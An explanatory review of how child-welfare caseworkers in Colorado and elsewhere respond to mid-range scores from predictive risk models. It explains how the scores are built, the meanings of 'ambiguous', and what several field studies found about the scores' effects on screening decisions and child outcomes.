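# Why Decision-Makers Disregard Mid-Range Risk Scores, and Whether Explanations Can Help

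## What does a risk score in the middle of the scale mean?

Caseworkers at the child welfare agency of Douglas County, Colorado, paid attention to computed risk scores at the top and bottom of the scale but disregarded those in the middle. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report this finding in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, based on transcripts of the staff's meetings. The caseworkers saw each score as a number from 1 to 20, with a percentage beside it and no reasons for either.

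A risk score is a number, computed from a person's records, that ranks or estimates the chance of a future event. The event is nearly always unwanted, such as a new arrest, a return to hospital or harm to a child. A predictive risk model, a statistical model fitted to the records of many past cases, produces the score. Judges use these scores when they set bail. Parole boards, police officers and hospitals also use them.

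Child welfare agencies decide early and quickly whether to investigate a family. When a teacher, police officer or relative reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, agency staff either screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which usually ends the matter. Agencies in the United States receive about four million of these calls a year and cannot visit every family, according to Grimon and Mills (2026). Their paper, *Better Together?*, describes a field experiment with a scoring tool in another, unnamed Colorado county.

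In all of these agencies a person still makes the decision. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues designed the Douglas County tool so that staff could screen in a low-scoring report and screen out a high-scoring one (*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, 2019). Staff in the unnamed county did not have to open the tool. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that supervisors in Northampton County received a score alongside the usual case records and kept their discretion.

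The developers' case for using a risk score in Douglas County came largely from the two ends of the scale. Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old reports and found that staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1, of whom 0.3 percent went into care outside the home within two years. Staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with a score of 20, of whom 27 percent were reported again and went into care within two years. These figures don't show what staff should do with a score in the middle, such as 10.

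### From case records to a number

The Douglas County developers started with 221,519 rows of past data from the Denver area, each representing one child on one report. For every row they computed features, which are numerical facts about the case, such as the child's age, the number of allegations in the past three, six, twelve and twenty-four months, the days since the last report, and the time a family had spent on public benefits. They left out 41 features relating to race. Of the remaining 460, 218 describe public benefits, 155 describe earlier contact with the child welfare system, 51 give ages and genders, 10 cover open cases, and 26 record who appears on the current report and in what role, but none describes what the reporter alleges.

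Each row also includes an outcome, which is whether the child went into out-of-home care within 24 months. The developers treat placement as a proxy for serious harm, but the proxy has an obvious weakness because placement depends partly on what the agency chooses to do.

A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and passes the sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

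$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{460}x_{460}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose, using invented weights, that the constant is −4, each report in the past year adds 0.4, and an earlier placement adds 0.9. A child with no reports and no placement has z = −4, which gives a probability of about 1.8 percent. A child with three reports and an earlier placement has z = −1.9, which gives about 13 percent.

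An ordinary logistic regression with 460 features will fit patterns that occur in the data by chance. The developers therefore used the lasso, a regularised version that finds the weights that predict best while keeping the sum of their absolute values under a fixed limit. This limit makes many weights exactly zero, which removes their features from the model. The developers fitted the weights on about 70 percent of the rows and tested the model on the rest. XGBoost, which combines hundreds of decision trees, predicted somewhat better on the test, but they kept the lasso because it was easier to deploy and interpret.

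The last step replaces the probability with a rank. The developers sorted the predicted probabilities for greater Denver and divided them into twenty groups of equal size, or ventiles. Scores run from 1, for the 5 percent with the lowest predicted risk, to 20, for the 5 percent with the highest. A new child gets the score of the group that their predicted probability falls into. If a report names several children, it gets the highest score among them, so a report with a score of 12 may well include a sibling who scored 3.

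A ranking doesn't show how much children's risks differ. Children who score 20 might face four times the risk of those who score 19, or barely more. A child's score also depends on the population used to set the cut-offs. Families in Douglas County, a wealthy suburb, tend to have lower predicted risks than families elsewhere around Denver, so a disproportionate number of its children get low scores. A child there who scores 10 is near the middle of the risk ranking for greater Denver, but would rank somewhat higher among Douglas County children alone.

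### Discrimination, calibration and the base rate

A model can rank people correctly by risk and still get their probabilities wrong, so statisticians judge its ranking and its probabilities separately. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard definitions.

Discrimination is the extent to which a model gives higher probabilities to people who later have the event than to people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen child who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Grimon and Mills report 0.76 for the tool in their county, so the model ranks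 roughly one such pair in four in the wrong order. That is respectable for this kind of prediction, but it leaves plenty of room for error about any one family.

The AUC depends only on the order of a model's predicted probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of them by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a patient at extreme risk would then appear to be at very low risk. Each child's ventile score, from 1 to 20, would also stay the same.

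Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 14 in every 100 children with a predicted risk of 14 percent will enter care. Vaithianathan and colleagues use the word for a narrower check: whether children of different races, ages and genders who share a score enter care at similar rates. The rates were similar in the test data from greater Denver. However, a tool could pass this check with all its percentages too high, as long as they were too high for everyone.

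Another factor is the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole group. About 2 percent of the children in the unnamed county's experiment entered foster care while it ran. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found a similar share over two years in a large county in the western United States that uses the same kind of tool. The average score in that county was 11, just past the middle of the scale, even though about 98 percent of the children stayed out of care. This is expected because twenty equal groups numbered from 1 to 20 average 10.5 however rare the event is.

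### What a 12 means

Some of the percentages that go with the two Colorado tools' scores have been published. The rank column follows from the definition of a ventile.

| Tool | Score | Share of reference population in lower groups | Chance of placement within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | 8 or lower | 35% at most | under 5% |
| Douglas County | 20 | 95% | 35% |
| Unnamed county | 1 | none | under 0.5% |
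| Unnamed county | 15 | 70% | 14% |
| Unnamed county | 20 | 95% | 48% |

Even a score of 20 corresponds to a risk below 50 percent in both counties, so reading 10 out of 20 as 50 percent greatly overstates the risk. The risk also rises very unevenly along the scale. In the unnamed county, it rises by about 14 percentage points from a score of 1 to 15, or one point per step, and by another 34 from 15 to 20, or nearly seven per step.

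Eleven groups lie below a score of 12, so a child with that score has a higher predicted risk than 55 percent of the reference population. Eight groups, or 40 percent of the population, lie above it.

In the unnamed county, a score of 12 must mean a less than 14 percent chance of removal from home, because a 15 means 14 percent. In Douglas County, the chance should be higher than for a score of 8, which is under 5 percent, and Eiermann and colleagues note that the predicted rates differed only moderately across the middle of the scale. A 12 seems most likely to mean a chance between 5 and 10 percent, though these figures are not enough to be sure. A child with a 12 is at more risk than most reported children but will still very probably stay at home.

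Like the ranks, the percentages apply to a particular population and period. In the unnamed county's figures, the top group has a 48 percent chance and each of the next five has at least 14 percent, so the average across all twenty equal groups is at least 5.9 percent. Yet only about 2 percent of the children in the experiment entered care. The experiment lasted 17 months, so no child was followed for a full two years, and the developers had fitted the model to older data that included other counties. Either fact could explain much of the gap, but an agency that wants to take the 14 percent literally ought to check it against its own outcomes.

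### Four meanings of "ambiguous"

Calling a mid-range score "ambiguous" can mean at least four different things, and a score that is ambiguous in one sense may be clear in the others.

A risk score in the middle of the scale may mean only that it falls in the middle of a ranking. A "mid-range score" is a score near the middle of the displayed scale, whatever the probability behind it. Every ranked population has a middle, so we can't infer from it how common the event is or how good the model is.

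Or it may mean that the probability is near 50 percent, where the outcome is hardest to call. Someone who predicts "no placement" for a child with an 8 percent chance will be right 92 times in 100. For a child with a 48 percent chance the same prediction will be right about half the time. On this meaning the most ambiguous score in the unnamed county is a 20, and the mid-range scores are fairly easy to call. (A 20 is still very informative, since it puts the child's chance many times above the base rate. Being informative and being decisive are different things.)

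A third possibility is that the probability is close to the decision threshold, above which acting is better than not acting, given the harm each kind of error would do. Thresholds are often far below 50 percent. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of surgery for an ovarian tumour. Doctors often recommend the more extensive operation once the chance of cancer reaches 10 percent, because missing a cancer does much more harm than operating on a benign growth. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5 to 40 percent. A doctor who uses a 10 percent threshold will find it harder to decide about a patient at 9 or 11 percent than about one at 50 percent.

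The same holds for child welfare. If the unnamed county investigated whenever the chance of placement exceeded 10 percent, the close calls would fall below a score of 15, quite possibly in the middle of the scale. With a threshold of 30 percent, they would fall between 15 and 20, and a 12 would be a clear case for screening out, on the score alone. Whether a mid-range score is a close call therefore depends on the threshold, and the choice of threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be.

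Finally, the estimate may be imprecise, and a predicted 15 percent looks the same on a screen however precise it is. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) considers patients who may put off treatment if their risk is below 10 percent and whose doctors would strongly advise it above 20 percent. If the model's estimate is 15 percent, give or take one point, the patient is clearly between the two thresholds. If the plausible range runs from 5 to 30 percent, the patient could belong in any of the three groups. The Douglas County screen showed a score and a percentage, but no range for either.

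Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested how large this imprecision can get in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They trained models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and varied the choices that researchers make: the type of model, the handling of missing values, and the hospital that supplied the data. This gave 594 versions. They trained each version on 100 random samples of patients, which produced 59,400 models, and applied all of them to the same 100 women.

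The models were good by the usual standards, with an average AUC above 0.9, but their estimates for individual women differed widely. Even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the central 95 percent of the estimates for a woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one woman they spanned 99. Larger samples did little to narrow the range. When the researchers kept one version fixed and varied only the sample, the average range shrank to 4 points, so most of the variation came from choices that users of a finished model never see. With a threshold of 10 percent, an average of about 11 percent of the models led to a different decision from the majority.

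These results do not transfer directly to child welfare. More than a third of the tumours were malignant, and Barreñada and colleagues note that the ranges would be narrower for a rare event. But even a narrow range matters if the threshold lies inside it. Their study also shows why good calibration does not guarantee consistent scores for an individual. Calibration is measured across groups, so two models that perform equally well for the group can give the same woman very different scores.

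The reference class problem is a deeper difficulty. A person's "own" risk is the rate among people with the same values on the features the model uses. Adding a feature puts the person in a different group, with a different rate. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the best model, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with the best model. If the model is right, a probability near 50 percent reflects aleatoric uncertainty. An imprecise estimate reflects epistemic uncertainty, which can occur anywhere on the scale, including at a score of 2 or 19.

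### Uncertain cases

All four meanings concern the score. The caseworkers also had a report to read, which could be clear or unclear at any score. A case is uncertain when the decision-maker's own evidence is ambiguous, whatever the score.

Most of the reports in the Douglas County transcripts were uncertain in this sense. Eiermann and colleagues trace the ambiguity to four sources. People who filed reports often did not know or did not mention important details. Parents in the middle of a divorce or custody dispute made claims about each other that staff found hard to believe or dismiss. Some families had such long histories with the agency or the courts that staff had difficulty seeing which parts bore on the new allegation. Even when the facts were reasonably plain, staff had to judge whether they were serious enough to justify an investigation. More data about the family might help with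 the missing details but would not help much with that last judgement.

Because neither Colorado model uses the content of the current allegation, the score can easily be low when the allegation requires an investigation, or high when it doesn't. The training that staff received in the unnamed county included two examples. In one, a child has no history with the agency, but the report makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. State law requires an investigation, however low the score. In the other, a child has a long history and probably a high score, but the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, so staff should not investigate. The right decision is clear in both cases. By the same reasoning, it can also be clear when the score is 12, or unclear when the score is 1 or 20.

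Grimon and Mills measured uncertainty from the notes that staff wrote during their discussions, not from the score. They searched the notes for question marks and for words such as "unclear" and "unknown", and found at least one for about 52 percent of the children. Giving staff access to the tool did not change how often these markers appeared. The measure is crude because a question mark may concern something as minor as a missing phone number, so 52 percent probably overstates the share of decisions that were in doubt. But it reflects what staff wrote about the family, and a count of mid-range scores would pick out a different set of children.

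## What did caseworkers do when the score was in the middle?

Staff in Douglas County tended to find no use for scores from the middle of the scale, even though most reports were uncertain cases in which they might have welcomed more evidence about the family. Eiermann and colleagues observed this in footage of some of the county's meetings, which the county filmed for them. Earlier studies of risk scores had mostly relied on case outcomes, hypothetical cases or interviews held afterwards.

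### How the meetings worked

Two or three "RED teams" (for "read, evaluate, direct") met in Douglas County each morning to review the previous day's reports. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, each team had at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, drawn from a pool of about 40 staff. Each team had to reach a consensus. The teams handled about 85 percent of all reports. The rest included emergencies, which could not wait for a meeting.

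The county introduced its scoring tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Each morning an administrator used an online randomiser to pick the teams that would see scores. The county filmed 52 meetings, but only 41 recordings saved properly. The transcripts of those 41 cover 207 reports, about five per meeting, and a random subset of these reports went to teams with access to the tool. The researchers timed each stage of the discussions and sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes twice, independently, before settling the differences.

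Teams first reviewed the family's history in agency and court records, which took three minutes on average. They then spent four and a half minutes reading the new report and just under three deliberating. The average discussion lasted about twelve minutes, which left less than two for everything else, including the score if the team had one. Teams with access to the score were supposed to open it only after this first deliberation, and then take it into account in their final decision.

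The county settled on that order after a four-week trial in which teams sometimes saw the score first and sometimes last. Showing it first could save time and reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but it risked leading teams to screen in reports with high scores without further thought. With the score shown last, a team had usually reached a decision before opening it. The score could then only support that decision or count against it, and a mid-range score such as 10 does neither very clearly.

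The left of the screen showed the score on a dial from 1 to 20. A chart beside the dial compared the predicted placement rate for that score with the rates for all the other scores, so anyone who looked at it could see how much the risk changed from one score to the next.

All staff had three hours of training, much of it on policy. It also covered what risk modelling is, how the developers built the model and how to obtain a score. The trainers stressed that the score summarised a family's history, contained nothing about the current allegation and did not dictate a decision. Staff also practised on anonymised cases.

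Caseworkers did not absorb all of this. Someone in the room could usually explain what the scores meant, but some caseworkers did not understand them or did not know which records went into them. Others admitted they had not read the training materials. One person compared this to graduate school, where you "only read the introduction, results, and discussion" of a paper.

### Scores that matched the decision

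When a team strongly favoured screening a report out and then saw a low score, it noted the match and went on to the next report. It did the same when it favoured screening in and saw a high score. Caseworkers said such a score "makes sense" or "sounds about right". One said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view.

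That is a lenient standard. Staff raised many objections to the tool when a score surprised them, but most of those objections apply equally to the scores they liked. For example, a score of 2 after a decision to screen out may be low largely because the family has few records, in which case it offers little reassurance about a new allegation.

### Scores in the middle

Mid-range scores frustrated people. One team reviewed an especially complex report, still could not tell whether the evidence justified an investigation, and then opened the score, which was an 8. "Which is probably about how we're feeling," a caseworker said. "It's like, eh?" A caseworker called a score of 12 on another report "a very neutral number for me" and added, "I don't know what that means." Someone also called scores towards the middle "useless".

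Eiermann and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the kind of decision staff had to make. The rules did not let a team postpone a decision, so it had to choose between screening in and screening out, using a score with twenty possible values. Staff seem to have treated scores in the middle of the scale as too weak to count either way, though they could have treated any score in the top half as support for screening in and any score in the bottom half as support for screening out.

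Teams also had a third option, which was to choose a placement rate above which they would lean towards an investigation, then check whether each score's rate was above it. The researchers saw no team do this. The teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20 and never the placement rate beside it. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff may have focused on the most prominent number on the screen, or may have seen that the rates differed only moderately across the middle and found them unhelpful. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, because people seldom mention something they haven't looked at.

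The score of 8 out of 20 put the child's risk below that of 60 percent of the reference population, with a chance of placement under 5 percent. The caseworker's remark treated the 8 as a match for the team's own doubt, as if it meant "could go either way". The score would not have settled the team's doubt about the new allegation, but the team seems to have missed the information it did provide.

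County policy gave staff little reason to look harder at reports with mid-range scores. Managers planned to review any high-scoring report that a team wanted to screen out, and to occasionally review low-scoring reports that teams had screened in. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe no similar check for mid-range scores.

An agency can attach a consequence to a mid-range score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in Pennsylvania, uses a similar tool with a 1-to-20 scale. If the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven years old, the software labels the report low-risk and sets the default to screening out. Supervisors can override the default and regularly do. A 12 may not mean the same probability in both counties, but a call screener in Allegheny County who sees the low-risk label at least knows that it favors screening out.

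### Scores that disagreed

Staff talked most about scores that surprised them. They often had a number in mind before they opened the score, and sometimes they made a game of guessing it. One caseworker guessed 8 and, after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", decided to "stick with 8". Staff expected families with longer histories to get higher scores.

When a score defied their expectations, teams usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the score. They often complained that the model gave too much weight to the past. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother, and the team wanted an investigation. A caseworker speculated that without the family's earlier records the score "would be a 1", because the model did not consider the new injury. Another team screened out a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the concerns about the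 parents' substance use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

Caseworkers also suspected that certain risk factors raised scores too much, especially parents' drinking, allegations of sexual abuse, and abuse allegations involving young children. One report alleged alcohol abuse but added that the parents had "been sober for two weeks". The team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol".

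The remaining complaints were about context that the model lacked. Staff knew which reporters they trusted, what services a family could get, and where a child slept under a custody arrangement. In one case, they argued that old allegations against a biological parent had inflated the score, although the child did not stay overnight with that parent and the new report concerned a step-parent. In another case, the team screened out a report of suspected neglect with a score of 19. A caseworker had heard nothing to suggest that the child was malnourished, and the child had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school.

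Some of these objections were sound, such as the one about the child's new injury, but others were mistaken. One caseworker guessed that a score was "probably low" because the family's history contained only a single drink-driving charge, but the model used no criminal records. The drinking described in a new report also could not have raised that report's score, though earlier reports about the same family might have.

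Other objections had no bearing on whether the score was right. Staff justified four decisions to screen out by saying that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules allow staff to deal with new concerns within an open assessment, so this is a good reason not to start another one. But a child in such a family may still have a high chance of placement, so the team could have accepted the high score and still screened the report out.

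### Did scores change decisions?

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. The score was 16, and a caseworker then urged the others to take the ambiguity seriously, since the child had lacerations that might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse. The team had decided to screen out the other report, which alleged sexual abuse, because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable", and the team contacted the colleagues handling the open referral to propose investigating both together.

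Both teams responded to the score by going back to evidence they already had. In the unnamed Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, discussion notes suggest that access to the tool similarly drew attention to information the model did not use. The report with the lacerations is also a clear example of a score tipping the decision in an uncertain case. Eiermann and colleagues give no such example for a score of 8, 10 or 12.

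They also tested whether decisions followed scores across the transcripts, using a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{screen in})}{1-P(\text{screen in})} = a + b \times \text{score}$$

A positive *b* would mean that teams screened in higher-scoring reports more often. The estimate was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). An estimate at least this far from zero would be common if there were no association, so the researchers did not detect one. They take the result as confirmation that scores seldom led staff to reconsider.

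The regression is weaker confirmation than it looks, partly because its estimate is imprecise. The range within two standard errors of the estimated slope is about −0.10 to 0.06. At the top of that range, the odds of screening in a report with a score of 20 would be about three times the odds for a report with a score of 1. The developers' figures from before the tool was introduced show that 46 percent of children were screened in at a score of 1 and somewhat under 60 percent at a score of 20. Those figures imply a slope of no more than about 0.03, which is well inside the range. The regression is therefore consistent with both no relationship and the weak one that existed before anyone saw a score.

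The slope is also a poor measure of the tool's influence. If staff never opened the tool but judged families by the same history that the model uses, their decisions would still correlate with the scores. A better test would compare the slopes for teams that saw the scores and teams that did not. The randomised trial of the tool allowed that kind of comparison and found small changes in investigation rates.

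The regression also doesn't isolate the middle of the scale, because it fits one slope to all twenty scores. If teams had acted on scores of 1 to 4 and 17 to 20 and ignored everything between, the regression would still produce a single slope, and nobody could tell from it which scores teams had responded to. Separate estimates for low, middle and high scores would help, but with 207 reports at most, each group would be small.

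If extreme scores had often swayed decisions, a positive association should have appeared, given enough data. The transcripts mainly show a difference in attention. Staff treated very high and very low scores as meaningful, especially when they agreed with them, but still screened out at least two reports with a score of 19. Two reports account for the observed difference in final decisions, and one of them had a score of 16, which is not very extreme.

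### How strong is the evidence about the middle?

The direct evidence is a handful of remarks. Eiermann and colleagues write that caseworkers "repeatedly" expressed frustration with mid-range scores, but they give no count and don't define which scores count as mid-range. They quote reactions to two particular scores, plus the word "useless". They could tell speakers apart within a meeting but not across meetings, so some of these remarks may come from the same person.

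The study also doesn't give the number of reports that teams discussed with a score, or how many of those scores were in the middle, which makes the finding harder to judge. Two changed decisions among 50 reports would suggest more influence than two among 150. The study leaves out what the teams decided after seeing the 8 and the 12. A caseworker might call a 12 neutral and still feel relieved that it wasn't a 19, in which case the score had some effect.

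The setting also limits the finding. The study covered one wealthy suburban county soon after it introduced the tool, when staff had little experience of what a given score tended to mean. The developers have since updated the model, and the teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic. The share of reports the county screens in also fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025. Eiermann and colleagues caution that staff elsewhere, or with more training, might respond differently.

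Being filmed may also have affected how caseworkers behaved. One told another that the research was "why they're watching us". The researchers doubt that people censored themselves much, because the staff didn't know what questions the study would ask and chatted freely about their personal interests. If filming had any effect, it probably made staff more dutiful about a tool their managers had just introduced, which makes their open dismissals of mid-range scores somewhat easier to believe.

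About three months before the launch, when the developers ran mock meetings using recent reports, staff had sounded much more enthusiastic. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a strong consensus that the scores helped people look beyond the immediate allegation and think more critically. Several times, staff pointed to cases they would have thought about differently without the score. But the mock meetings included reports on which the score and the original decision disagreed, and staff learned afterwards what had happened to each family, which real teams did not learn at the end of a discussion. Staff may also have been less critical of the tool with its developers in the room.

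Despite these gaps, the transcripts record people making real decisions about children, which researchers rarely get to observe. They are good evidence that some caseworkers could not tell what a mid-range score meant, but much weaker evidence of how common that reaction was or how many decisions it changed.

### Would an explanation have helped?

The study raises the possibility that explanations would help, but it did not test any, so it cannot show whether reasons would have made a 12 more useful. Eiermann and colleagues do not include explanations of the score among their suggestions for future research, which include more training, policies that encourage greater deference to scores, and tools that analyse the text of the allegation.

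The transcripts give some grounds for the idea. When a score surprised staff, they wanted to know the reasons for it. The screen showed none, so they made up their own, and some were wrong. A list of the facts that had raised or lowered the score most would have shown the team that blamed "the alcohol" whether it was right. But that team disagreed with its score, while the caseworker who saw the 12 had the more basic problem of not knowing what the number meant. Showing the placement rate more prominently, or agreeing on a threshold, might have solved that problem without giving any reasons for the score.

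## Do other field studies find that scores matter only at the extremes?

Only some do. In Northampton County, giving supervisors a risk score changed decisions mainly for the children at highest predicted risk. But in a large western county, screening decisions seem to have changed about as much at medium scores as at low ones, and staff in Allegheny County began investigating fewer reports with low and moderate scores. A randomised trial in Colorado fits neither pattern. Children had fewer injuries when staff could see scores, yet high scores were barely more likely than low ones to lead to an investigation.

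Unlike the analysis of the Douglas County transcripts, these studies compare decisions made with a score and without one.

### Northampton County

Baron and colleagues ran a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When they could see the risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but little changed for lower-risk cases. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, which suggests that the extra attention went to the right families. However, part of the fall could have come from foster care itself, if it reduced children's contact with the adults named in earlier reports.

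Of the field studies, this one comes closest to supporting the idea that only extreme scores matter, but it found an effect at only one extreme. Very low scores, which Douglas County staff welcomed as support for screening out, apparently changed little, perhaps because hardly any children with such scores enter foster care anyway. A supervisor who took every low score seriously could not reduce placements by much.

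Comparing "highest predicted risk" with "lower-risk cases" also groups mid-range scores with low ones. A small change at scores around 10 could go undetected in an average that includes many children with scores of 2 or 3.

### Low and medium scores in a western county

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county where a software limitation kept some teams from seeing the risk score. From December 2021, teams that met in the morning could open it, but those that met in the afternoon could not. The data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain 129,479 observations, each for one child on one report. Teams could screen a report out, send it for an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation.

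Their screen gave more guidance on mid-range scores than the one in Douglas County. It showed a colour, from green to red, and one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", beside the score from 1 to 20. The yellow "medium" category ended at 14. About 15 percent of reports fell into it and about half had a lower label, so it probably covered three or four scores, such as 11 to 14. The score of 8 that one Douglas County team found unhelpful would probably have been labelled "low" on this screen.

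Haim and Vaithianathan report in their abstract that access to the score reduced screen-ins for low-risk reports and had no effect at higher risk. The difference between low and medium risk is less clear in their detailed results. They estimated the effect for each label in two ways. One analysis, of 6,845 observations, compares reports on which the team used the tool with reports on which it did not. The other, of 22,792 observations, compares reports for which the tool was available, even if nobody opened it, with reports for which it was not. The figures below add the tool's general effect to the extra effect for each label, and are from the analyses that adjust for supervisor, date and type of report.

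| Label | Change in screen-in rate when the team used the tool | Change when the tool was available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 points | −3.7 points |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

When teams used the tool, screen-ins fell by about 9 percentage points at both low and medium scores and hardly changed at the two ends. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the transcripts. But the extra effects for low and medium scores are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. In the availability column, the medium and low estimates are too close to tell apart. The clearest result in that column is that screen-ins rose by 8.5 points for high scores relative to very low ones.

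The type of response changed too. When teams used the tool on medium-risk reports, informal assessments fell by about 14 points and formal investigations rose by about 6. Teams seem to have chosen informal assessment, the middle option, less often, although one might have expected a medium score to encourage it. The pattern nearly vanishes in the availability analysis, so it may reflect which reports teams chose to look up.

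The design has more serious problems. Haim and Vaithianathan call it a difference-in-differences study, which would compare the gap between morning and afternoon decisions after the launch with the same gap before it. However, the timestamps were too unreliable to identify morning and afternoon sessions throughout the period, and they concede that this made a simple version of the method impossible. Teams also chose whether to use the tool. In a raw comparison of 12,243 observations after the launch, teams screened in 46 percent of the children when they used it and 39 percent when they did not. In the regression on the smaller sample, even without adjustments, the rate was 6 points lower when teams used the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan do not reconcile the two results. Their study is a reason to doubt that medium scores had no effect, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect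 was.

Another of their tests gives more support to the idea that extremes matter. They compared reports just above and just below each boundary between labels, which had almost the same predicted risk but different colours. Moving from orange to red raised both screen-ins and formal investigations, while moving from yellow to orange, at the top of the medium category, made no detectable difference. Moving from "very low" to "low" reduced screen-ins, which is the wrong direction and hard to explain. The comparison tests the label more than the number, since a 14 and a 15 may represent nearly the same risk. Staff seem to have treated red as a signal to act, but not orange.

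The effects faded over time, even though teams opened the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have absorbed its lessons or learned to ignore it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate.

### Fewer injuries without following the score

Colorado has had two randomised trials. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the one in Douglas County, which also produced the transcripts. As Grimon and Mills summarise the results, discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the county randomised teams each day rather than families, so a family reported again could move from the group without scores to the group with them. These effects are averages over all scores, so they can't show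 whether mid-range scores mattered.

Grimon and Mills avoided the second problem in the unnamed Colorado county by randomising households, so each of the 4,681 children stayed in the same group for the whole trial, however many reports came in. They then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers never had.

Children whose teams had access to scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The evidence for injuries alone is a little weak (p = 0.068), but an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components moved in the same direction. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 percent, though Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance.

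Staff did not achieve this by investigating the children with the highest scores. They investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they had access to the tool, and the rate barely varied with the score in either group. Eiermann and colleagues ran a regression on the Douglas County transcripts to test whether staff screened in higher-scoring reports more often. The same test would probably have found no such pattern here either.

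A tool can nevertheless help people whose decisions do not track its scores. Let *D* be 1 if staff investigate a child and 0 if they do not, let *B* be the harm that an investigation would prevent, and let *s* be the child's score. Among children with the same score, the average harm prevented is:

$$E[DB \mid s] = P(D=1 \mid s)\,E[B \mid s] + \mathrm{Cov}(D,B \mid s)$$

The first term depends on how many children with that score staff investigate. The second, the covariance, depends on whether staff choose the children who would benefit most. A regression of decisions on scores can detect changes only in the first term.

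Suppose 100 children have a score of 12, and an investigation would protect 10 of them. If staff choose 30 children to investigate at random, they will reach 3 of those 10 on average. If they choose the 30 by reading the reports carefully, they might reach 8, even though the investigation rate is still 30 percent.

Grimon and Mills found signs that the tool helped staff make better choices about which children to screen in, even though the overall screen-in rate stayed the same. Children whom staff screened out had less later harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, if the team had access to the tool. Because the agency had not investigated these children after the first report, the difference suggests that staff made better choices about whom to screen out. Among the children whom staff screened in, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent with the tool, compared with 6 percent without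 it.

Staff also have good reasons not to follow the score closely. The score estimates how likely a child is to enter care, but staff need to know how much another visit would help. About 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and many high-scoring children had open cases. Sometimes the law requires a particular decision regardless of the score.

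The discussion notes partly explain how a score could help staff who did not follow it. Teams with access to the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and this increase appeared across the whole range of scores. They were also about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", an increase that appeared in the top three-fifths of scores, including the middle fifth. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool spared staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for what had changed. If so, a mid-range score could be useful without pointing towards either decision. Staff also wrote down mid-range scores about as often as scores at the ends, and did so in at least 73 percent of cases overall.

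When teams saw the score may explain part of the contrast with Douglas County. Teams in the unnamed county opened it before deliberating, not afterwards as in Douglas County, so a score of 10 could still lead them to ask about the family's history. This is only a guess, because the trial did not vary the order and the unnamed county's teams were also larger, with about five members.

Almost all the gains came from complex referrals. Access to the tool reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations when the notes contained a marker of uncertainty, but the effect was close to zero otherwise. The gains were also concentrated in referrals discussed for at least 15 minutes and in those involving children with a recent hospital visit that might have involved maltreatment. These findings held after adjusting for the risk score, so higher scores in complex cases don't fully explain them.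 Douglas County staff complained that mid-range scores were uninformative in uncertain cases, so this is the strongest evidence against disregarding the tool in such cases.

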